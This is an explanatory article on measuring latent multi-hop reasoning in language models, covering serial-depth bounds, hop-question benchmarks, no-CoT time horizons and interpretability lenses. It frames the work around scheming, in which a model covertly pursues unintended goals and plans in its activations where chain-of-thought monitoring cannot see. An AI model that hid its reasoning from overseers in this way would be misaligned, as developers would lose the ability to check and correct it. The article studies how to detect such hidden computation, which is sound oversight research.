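# Can interpretability tools detect multi-step reasoning that a language model does not write down?

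## How a model can reason in steps without writing them down

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Given a hard question, many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read that text to check what their systems are doing. But a model can also go through several intermediate steps without writing any of them down, which is called latent reasoning. These steps take place in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, so they don't appear in the output.

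Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such networks, and its tools can sometimes recover unwritten steps. Their reliability matters for AI safety mainly because of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing cooperative. If a model planned entirely in its activations, its written text would be a poor guide to the plan. Several of the tools can make a two-step computation look like a single step, and some can make a computation look longer than it is. These errors are easy to overlook, and understanding them requires a rough picture of how the network computes.

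### From a prompt to the next word

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. At first, this vector encodes little more than which token is there. The model then runs it through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

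A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the size of the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. For example, an MLP can supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

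After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and starts again from the first layer. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the vector at the top of the stack as a plain sum:

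final vector = starting vector + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer L)

This formula is convenient but slightly misleading, because it hides how the layers' contributions depend on each other. The MLP in layer 20 computes its output from whatever the earlier layers have already added to the stream, so a late term in the sum can depend entirely on an early one.

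### Two hops and a shortcut

A person would probably complete the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two hops. A hop is one step of looking up or computing something whose result the next step needs. The first hop goes from Dallas to Texas, and the second goes from Texas to Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops but appears in neither the prompt nor the final answer.

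In simplified form, a transformer could do this within one forward pass as follows:

1. In an early layer, the MLP at the position of "Dallas" adds a direction standing for Texas to the residual stream.
2. In a later layer, attention copies that information to the final position, where the stream already holds the information that the prompt asks for a capital.
3. In that layer or one above it, the MLP at the final position receives "Texas" and "capital" together and adds a direction that raises the score of "Austin".

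One MLP cannot do both lookups, because it computes its whole output at once from a single input. The lookup that needs Texas must therefore happen in a later layer than the one that produces Texas, and the model outputs no text between the two.

The model may not use Texas at all, though. If its training text often put Dallas, "capital" and Austin close together, a single MLP could store a direct association between the words of the question and the answer. This would be a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the bridge entity. Both routes produce "Austin", so the output alone can't show which one the model used.

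In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, used both routes at once. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". A model that used only the shortcut would presumably still have answered "Austin", so this is good evidence that the Texas step affected the answer.

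A model can perform more operations than steps, because some operations run in parallel. In their experiments, suppressing the activity that stood for Dallas weakened the activity for Texas but left the activity for "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model determined in parallel which state was in question and what kind of word to produce. Computational depth counts only the steps that must happen one after another because each uses the result of the last, so two lookups done in parallel have a depth of one.

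### The depth an architecture allows

"Depth" can mean the longest chain of dependent steps that an architecture allows, the chain that a model uses on a particular prompt, or the chain that a tool reports. Suppose a 60-layer model answers the Dallas question by way of Texas. The architecture allows dozens of lookups in sequence, but the model uses two, and a tool that draws a single arrow from Dallas to Austin reports only one.

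Researchers can estimate the allowed depth without running the model. Because it is hard to say what counts as a layer across different designs, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a measure from complexity theory instead of counting layers. It breaks the network into a circuit of elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, and counts the operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps.

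The paper's worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply its nonlinear function. The second takes four, because it also has to sum four numbers, which takes two steps. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to sum, for a total depth of nine.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such path that never passes through anything a person can read. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens, so the path covers one forward pass. The published figures are upper bounds in two senses. First, the depth is formally defined by the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so any circuit researchers can write down gives only an upper bound on the depth.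 Second, the depth limits how much the network could compute in series, and the network may do less. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand, from 4,490 for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest. Their automatic calculator gave figures about 28% higher for the same networks because it misses some ways of making the circuit shallower.

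All this depends on what counts as readable, which the definition leaves to the user. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a rule. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, if its developers have not added new symbols without a human meaning, and if they have not modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. The rule is generous. A chain of thought that drifts into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable, which the researchers accept because they want a number that developers can settle before training starts. For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula:

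depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual-stream vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the text length adds only 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight chain-of-thought model above 17,000, and only slow growth in recent years.

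Depth counts elementary operations, 86 per layer in the example just given. A lookup such as Dallas to Texas uses at least an MLP's worth of them, so a depth in the thousands does not mean thousands of hops. Some of the allowed depth may also be of little use for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scores high because it contains long chains of very small computations, and the Redwood researchers attribute this score to a flaw in their own definition.

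### Why writing the steps down adds depth

Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention in layer 20 can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 40 computed there. A result that first appears near the top therefore has few layers left to process it. In an ordinary transformer, it can return to the bottom only as a written token, which enters at layer 1 and passes through every layer. After writing "Dallas is in Texas", a model can use all its layers for the second reasoning step. Over 1,000 written tokens, a 60-layer model can run up to 60,000 layers in series, but no more than 60 between one readable token and the next.

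Theoretical work supports this picture. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that a chain of thought lets transformers, especially shallow ones, do inherently serial computation that they otherwise could not. A standard test case is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a chain of links joins two points. This is roughly the Dallas question with any number of hops. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) reports that a transformer can solve this problem for inputs of every length if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, but that under widely held conjectures no transformer of fixed depth can. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the same problem to argue that one long chain of thought can match exponentially many short ones. These results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not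 imply that a model with dozens of layers must write anything down to complete two hops.

Some newer designs let information return to lower layers without passing through text. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final hidden state back into its first layer in place of a token. Redwood Research estimates that a thousand such steps would give a thousand times the opaque depth of a single forward pass. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it emits each token, which multiplies that block's depth by the number of loops.

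Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, when journalists reported that OpenAI had used it in part of its Astra model. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). Raschka notes that looping adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would, and does not by itself suppress written reasoning. That seems right, but how much computation it adds still matters. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even a doubling of depth equals years of growth among conventional models, and they think it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models.

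### The depth a model uses and the depth a tool reports

The depth a network allows is weak evidence of how many steps it used for a particular answer. A very deep network can still answer the Dallas question by the shortcut. For written reasoning, Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly treat a budget of written steps as a cap on serial computation in *Time-for-Accuracy*, then delete steps to measure how many are necessary. Latent steps have to be located before they can be deleted. A model may also use more than one depth for the same answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it ran a two-step route and a shortcut side by side. In a case like that, it makes more sense to ask whether the longer route affects the output than to look for a single depth.

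Researchers have several families of tools for finding out:

- Behavioural tests put multi-hop questions to a model, leave it no room to write reasoning, and infer the unwritten steps from its pattern of right and wrong answers.
- Lenses translate an activation at a middle layer into a ranked list of words.
- Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some piece of information, such as the bridge entity, from a model's activations.
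- Interventions change, swap or remove part of an activation and record the effect on the output, as in the swap of Texas for California.
- Direct attribution divides the score of the final word among the components that added to the residual stream.
- Layer-removal scores measure how much the output changes when a layer is missing.
- Replacement models, such as the one in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, substitute more readable components called transcoders for a model's MLPs, so that researchers can draw an attribution graph of which internal features drove which others on one prompt.

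An interpretability tool can make two kinds of error. It can miss a step that the model takes, such as by reporting Dallas → Austin when the model computed Dallas → Texas → Austin, which makes the computation look shallower than it is. It can also report a step that the model does not take, such as by including Texas when the model went directly from Dallas to Austin, which makes the computation look deeper than it is. An explanation is faithful if it shows the steps the model actually takes. Checking only that it reproduces the model's output is a much weaker test, because an explanation with the wrong steps can still produce "Austin".

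Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge both dangers in their own attribution graphs. Mechanisms missing from a graph may overwhelm the effects it predicts, and a multi-hop connection in the graph may not exist in the underlying model. They also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Knowing how many steps a network's depth allows does little to catch either error. That limit could expose a tool that reported a longer chain than the network can hold, but in a network with dozens of layers, one-step and two-step accounts of a two-hop question both fall within it.

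## What question-answering tests show about unwritten reasoning

Behavioural tests use only a model's answers, so researchers can run them on commercial models whose activations they can't inspect. A model that answers a two-hop question correctly without writing anything first may have worked out the bridge entity in its activations.

The model may also have reached the answer some other way. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended route goes from Johansson to 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is a famous American, so a model has probably read her name near "United States" many times and could have memorised the association. It could also guess, because "United States"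 often follows "the country of". Sometimes part of a name makes the answer almost obvious, as "University of Washington" does when the question is which country the university is in. None of these routes requires the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

### Two-hop questions with the shortcuts removed

To rule out these shortcuts, Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES. They made questions from pairs of linked facts in Wikidata, a public database, and left out types of question whose subject and answer are naturally associated, such as a novel and the creator of its main character. This gave them about 100,000 questions. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and deleted every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, which left only 7,232.

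Their score, latent composability, counts only questions whose component facts the model already knows:

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly ÷ two-hop questions for which the model knows both single facts

They also exclude questions whose answers a model can guess without seeing the subject, and cases in which the model writes the bridge entity before the answer.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The best scored about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. With a chain of thought, models scored much higher, and their scores varied less with the type of bridge entity. So when the bridge entity was a year, the models knew both facts and could combine them in writing, but mostly failed to combine them silently. Larger models were only slightly better at this. It is unclear why years are so much harder. Yang and colleagues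 cite a proof that relations like these are harder to compose, but it covers only single-layer transformers.

The result for countries is based on only the 166 questions, out of 7,232 in SOCRATES, that have a country as the bridge entity, and 138 of those are about universities. Another 6,975 questions have a year as the bridge entity, so an average over the whole dataset would mostly reflect performance on those.

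The filter is also approximate, because most companies don't publish their training data. Yang and colleagues therefore used Google to search the web for documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Even after this stricter filter, scores stayed high on the types of question that models had answered well. The researchers also found signs of the bridge entity in the models' activations more often on the types of question with high scores. Both findings make it hard to attribute the country result to shortcuts alone.

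### Invented facts

Researchers can rule out memorised answers more firmly by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on documents about fictional characters. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

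The researchers created 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn the general skill. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions.

All four models learned the individual facts, and they could generally combine them when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open-weight models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability the model gave to the right city, which was about the same as for a city picked at random from the other answers.

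The order in which the models stored the facts does not seem to explain their failure. A model that looks up Russ's spouse in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 would find "Hay" only after passing the layer it needs next. But random storage would put the facts in the right order about half the time, giving an accuracy of around 50%, far above what the researchers saw. They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. It failed again when they added a training signal that rewarded it for representing the bridge entity at a middle layer.

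The models did much better when only one of the facts was new. A model fine-tuned on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. It already knew who created Python, but Kevin is fictional, so no earlier text could have linked him to that person. This is the strongest behavioural evidence of the three cases, because the model had to use both facts to answer and wrote neither down.

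Models also succeeded when two invented facts appeared together, either in one fine-tuning document or in the test prompt, but these successes are weaker evidence of unwritten reasoning. A document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing could lead the model to associate Russ with Showing directly, the kind of shortcut that SOCRATES filters out. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can follow links between the words there without having to recall either fact.

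The failures show only that these models did not combine facts they had learned separately through this kind of fine-tuning. Facts from ordinary pretraining may be easier to combine, perhaps because they appear many times and in many contexts. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial training setup can produce failures that would not occur in a normally trained model.

### Three hops and filler tokens

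Newer models can sometimes go further. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested two-, three- and four-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, using real facts in unlikely combinations. One three-hop question asks for the motto of a US state, and identifies the state by its place in the order of joining the union, which equals the atomic number of selenium. The intended route is:

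1. Selenium has atomic number 34.
2. The 34th state to join the union was Kansas.
3. The motto of Kansas is "Ad astra per aspera".

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, answered this question correctly. It probably hadn't memorised the answer, since few texts would mention selenium and the motto of Kansas together. But the correct answer doesn't show that the model represented Kansas, because it could have gone straight from "34th state" to the motto. Gemini failed when the same question used rhodium, which is element 45. Utah was the 45th state, and its motto is "Industry". Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in which questions Gemini got right.

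Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The dataset also avoids phrases that a model could treat as a name. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that asking for that president's birthday is closer to a one-hop question than a two-hop one. A similar shortcut may have raised the country scores in SOCRATES, if a model's representation of a well-known university already includes its country.

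In some of the tests, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens. These are the same for every question, so they contain no information about the answer.

| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

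Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Progress has also been uneven, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing worse than the older Opus 4. Greenblatt suggests that Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model, since it costs a third as much.

As in SOCRATES, missing knowledge explains little of the failure. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Accuracy also falls faster with each hop than it would if every hop succeeded independently and at the same rate. Under that assumption, Gemini's 60% on two hops would imply about 46% on three and 36% on four, but it scored 34% on three and about chance on four. Harder facts in the longer questions could cause some of that drop, but one would also expect it if too few usable layers remain for the later lookups.

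Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to work in parallel. They help even though they add no layers and barely change the opaque serial depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Perhaps the models already have enough layers for three hops but perform the lookups unreliably, and extra positions give them more attempts. Greenblatt's experiments don't test that explanation.

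Greenblatt considers the scores with filler more relevant to safety, because a model in ordinary use typically has some tokens available for unwritten reasoning. The scores without filler are probably cleaner for comparing serial depth between models.

Gemini could in principle have written out reasoning that the interface did not return. Google provides no way to turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply, showed the model 20 example questions, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back. Greenblatt puts the probability that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. The chance-level scores on four hops are evidence against such inflation, since hidden written reasoning should have helped there too. The limit of 20 tokens per reply is further evidence against it, because it left little space for reasoning, and raising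 the limit made no substantial difference.

In another experiment, Greenblatt put the needed facts into the prompt as tables, so the model only had to match entries. With the tables and question repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So the same model can link at least four steps when it doesn't have to recall the facts. This suggests that the difficulty is largely in retrieving a fact from memory at the right point in the forward pass, which fits the idea that each fact is available only in certain layers.

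### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

Hop questions are artificial. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarise a broader study called "Think Fast", published in June 2026. They and their colleagues ran 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use, and safety-related questions such as reasoning about scheming.

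The result for each model is a time horizon: the time that people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, the researchers fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to human solution time. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*a*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *a* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%.

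GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. That interval is wide, ranging from about 4.5-fold growth a year to about 1.4-fold. Much of the human data is also approximate. The researchers had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest.

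The researchers therefore also measured each problem's difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens an older OpenAI model, o3-mini, used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could skip about 1,500 tokens of written reasoning, and the figure doubled every 437 days. The two measures agree fairly well on the trend, so it is less likely to result from errors in the human times.

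For comparison, the evaluation organisation METR had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues attribute the gap to progress since GPT-4, which came mostly from written reasoning.

A long horizon shows what a model could do without writing, but not whether it actually hides its reasoning. The estimate may be too low, because models trained to reason in text may do unusually badly when forced to answer immediately. Memorisation raises the estimate, since some of the benchmarks test factual recall.

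### Results for newer models

At the trend's median rate, the horizon would have reached about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to be well ahead of that. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noted that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

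Members of the Think Fast team also ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they conclude that its horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the curve to the short-answer benchmarks alone gave 2.5 hours. The team considered this fit somewhat uninformative because the suite lacks longer tasks, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

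In the discussion under *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a critic objected that Astra might well solve some two-hour tasks. The critic argued that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't follow the assumed curve as tasks get longer. The team's numbers give the objection some support. With a horizon of 18.7 minutes and the fitted steepness of 0.554, the formula predicts about 26% success on two-hour tasks, compared with the zero assumed in the imaginary benchmarks. It also predicts 80% success only on tasks of about a minute and a half. Astra's success rate therefore falls very gradually as tasks get longer, and it is far from reliable on tasks just under 19 minutes.

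Rohan Subramani tested Astra on newly written multi-hop questions in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. The study is small and informal, with 24 prompts, but one set of questions is especially useful because each version adds links to the same chain. In the shortest version, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Longer versions make the model work out Belgrade from the Danube, then the Danube from the city of Ulm, then Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

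| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

A model that had memorised the final answer probably wouldn't do worse as the chain got longer. The last drop in Astra's accuracy, from 62% to 20%, came when it had to supply Einstein's birthplace, which is a well-known fact. The extra step itself seems to lower accuracy, even when the fact is easy.

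Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is around four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. Subramani first suspected that Astra could handle so many hops because its training data contained test problems, but considered this less likely after it did well on new questions. Astra may have skipped some of the steps.

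Astra's looped design may be the cause. Running a block of layers more than once could let the model look up a fact stored in an early layer after it has found the bridge entity. This would remove the ordering problem that Balesni and colleagues considered, and could help a lot even if the total depth grew only modestly. Subramani offers this as a hypothesis, and no published test separates its effect from those of Astra's other improvements over Sol.

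### Why minutes and hops can diverge

Subramani also points out that most of the hop questions Astra fails would take a person who knew the relevant facts less than two minutes to answer. Yet Astra's estimated horizon is many times longer than that. Both results can be true because the time a person needs measures how much work a task takes, while the number of hops measures how much of that work must happen in sequence.

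A transformer can do a lot of work in parallel. Greenblatt compared two sets of questions that differ mainly in whether all the lookups can happen at once. The easier set asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. The model can look up 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them to get 168. The harder set used similar facts but asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that has to wait for the addition. A person with a periodic table would need only a few more seconds for this extra step. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on the easier set and 7.3% on the harder one, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%.

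A model can also get a sum nearly right. When Gemini added six facts, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, even though the median total was 288. In a chain of hops, a small early error usually makes every later step wrong. For example, a model that takes selenium's atomic number to be 35 instead of 34 ends up with the motto of West Virginia.

People can also take a long time on a task for reasons that have little to do with how many sequential steps it requires. They read slowly, check their work and search their memories, whereas a model may recognise a familiar type of problem at once. Astra's horizons on individual benchmarks range from about 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an AI agent's actions. Filler tokens raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, although they add almost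 no serial depth.

The number of hops is also ambiguous because it depends on what counts as a hop. Astra scored 100% on a lookup benchmark in the Think Fast suite with chains of up to ten hops, but often failed on shorter chains of recalled facts. Greenblatt's tables showed the same contrast in Opus 4.5, which could follow four links given in a prompt but rarely completed three from memory.

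## Reading intermediate steps from a model's activations

Behavioural tests can suggest that a model used Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin, but researchers with access to the activations can look for Texas directly. They take the residual-stream vector at one token position after one layer, written *h* below, and translate it into something a person can read. They can do this with a linear probe, the logit lens, the tuned lens or the Jacobian lens (J-lens). All four tools mainly multiply *h* by a fixed set of numbers. They differ mostly in where those numbers come from, which largely determines whether a tool shows the bridge entity (here, Texas) or only the final answer.

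### Linear probes

A linear probe answers one question that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether an activation contains the information "Texas". The researcher collects activations from prompts that involve Texas and prompts that don't, labels them, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that this formula separates the two groups:

probability of Texas = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

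The dot product *w* · *h* multiplies each entry of *w* by the matching entry of *h* and adds up the results. It is large when *h* points in the direction of *w*.

A simpler kind of probe uses a difference between averages. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for bridge entities this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For China, the formula is:

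*w* = average *h* on prompts that imply China − average *h* across all the bridge entities

The prompts for each entity used different clues and asked different questions, so what they had in common was mainly the entity itself.

A probe can detect only what its builder chose to look for, whereas a lens ranks every token in the vocabulary and so can reveal an intermediate step that nobody specified in advance.

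### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the model's final rescaling and its fixed scoring matrix, written *W*, to the vector at a middle layer:

logit lens = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

Here "norm" is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable word is the one the model would output if the later layers added nothing.

The logit lens needs no training, but it relies on middle layers encoding words the same way the last layer does. Later layers change the encoding, so the lens often produces gibberish from early layers.

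*J-Space* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been" and "not". The bridge entity, "spider", and the word "legs" appeared only after layer 26, in the last quarter of the network, and the answer, "eight", followed at layer 29.

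### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which dates from 2023, adds a trained translator for each layer, made up of a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b*:

tuned lens = softmax(*W* · norm(*A* *h* + *b*))

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and adjust *A* and *b* until the lens's probabilities at each layer match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible.

The tuned lens hides intermediate steps because of that training target. Suppose the residual stream at layer 20 contains Texas, and the model will output "Austin". Training penalises a translator that gives "Texas", even though that correctly describes layer 20. It rewards a translator that uses any pattern in *h* that tends to occur with the final word, whether or not the model itself uses it.

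Some of the tuned lens's accuracy doesn't depend on the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the matrix *A* changed almost nothing. There, the lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of the constant *b*, which is the same for every prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens comes from measuring what a small change in *h* would do to the model's later output. If researchers add a small vector to *h* at position *t*, the remaining layers carry the change forward to the final vectors at that position and every later one. For a small enough change, the effect at a later position *t′* is approximately:

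change in final vector at *t′* ≈ (∂ final vector at *t′* / ∂ *h* at *t*) · change in *h* at *t*

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry gives the effect of one number in *h* on one number in the final vector. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over all starting positions, all positions from there onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

*J* = average over prompts, *t* and *t′* ≥ *t* of (∂ final vector at *t′* / ∂ *h* at *t*)

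J-lens = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

If *J* left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score for a single token. In simplified notation, it is:

score of token = (*d* · *h*) ÷ *r*

Here *d* is the J-lens direction for that token, and *r* is a scaling factor that is the same for every token. The ranking therefore depends only on how strongly *h* points along each direction. In effect, the J-lens is a set of linear probes, one for each vocabulary token, whose directions come from the model's computation rather than from labelled examples.

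The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with its use of the concept in that prompt. On the Dallas prompt, strengthening the Texas direction should mainly raise the score of "Austin", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone could translate Texas as "Austin" and hide the bridge entity. In other texts, the same direction might raise "Houston" or "cowboy". Averaging over many texts should largely cancel these particular effects, leaving the tendency to say "Texas". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The averaging doesn't require much text, since a J-lens built from only ten prompts beat the other two lenses in Anthropic's tests.

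On the spider prompt, the J-lens gave "spiders" at layer 21 of Gemma and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, it gave "legs" and "claws" instead. The J-lens showed the bridge entity several layers earlier than the logit lens did. Other researchers can repeat such tests fairly easily because Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* project offers ready-made lenses for 36 models.

### The J-space

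The J-lens supplies one direction for each token in the vocabulary, which is more directions than *h* has entries. Researchers can therefore write almost any activation as a mixture of these directions, and in many different ways. A mixture of thousands of words would explain very little, so Gurnee and colleagues allow only small ones. They define the J-space at each layer as the set of all vectors of this form:

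*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ, where no *a* is negative

Each *v* is a J-lens direction, and *k* is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest vector of this form, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. The J-space is not a separate region of the network. It is also not a linear subspace, because the sum of two J-space vectors may need up to 50 directions, which would put it outside the J-space.

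The researchers arrived at the figure of 25 by adding directions to the mixture until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 directions. These mixtures accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions could explain, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

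Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several can reflect the same one. After the model read the single word "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of those words appeared at any one position across all the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer.

### An answer that appears too early

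The difference between the lenses is clearest on a multi-hop prompt in which Mars is the bridge entity and "red" is the answer. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. They recorded each lens's top word at every layer from the early middle of the network onwards:

- The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".
- The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, and after that "Mars" and "red".
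- The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

A researcher who had only the tuned lens would probably conclude that the model had computed the answer by layer 38 and did nothing of interest afterwards. This conclusion would miss one of the computation's two steps. "Mars" appeared in the tuned lens's list at some layers, but ranked below the top word.

The tuned lens may give "red" before the model has worked out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this lens picks up early signs of what kind of word is coming, in this case a colour, then gives the most likely word of that kind. The J-lens's list includes "color", which fits this explanation.

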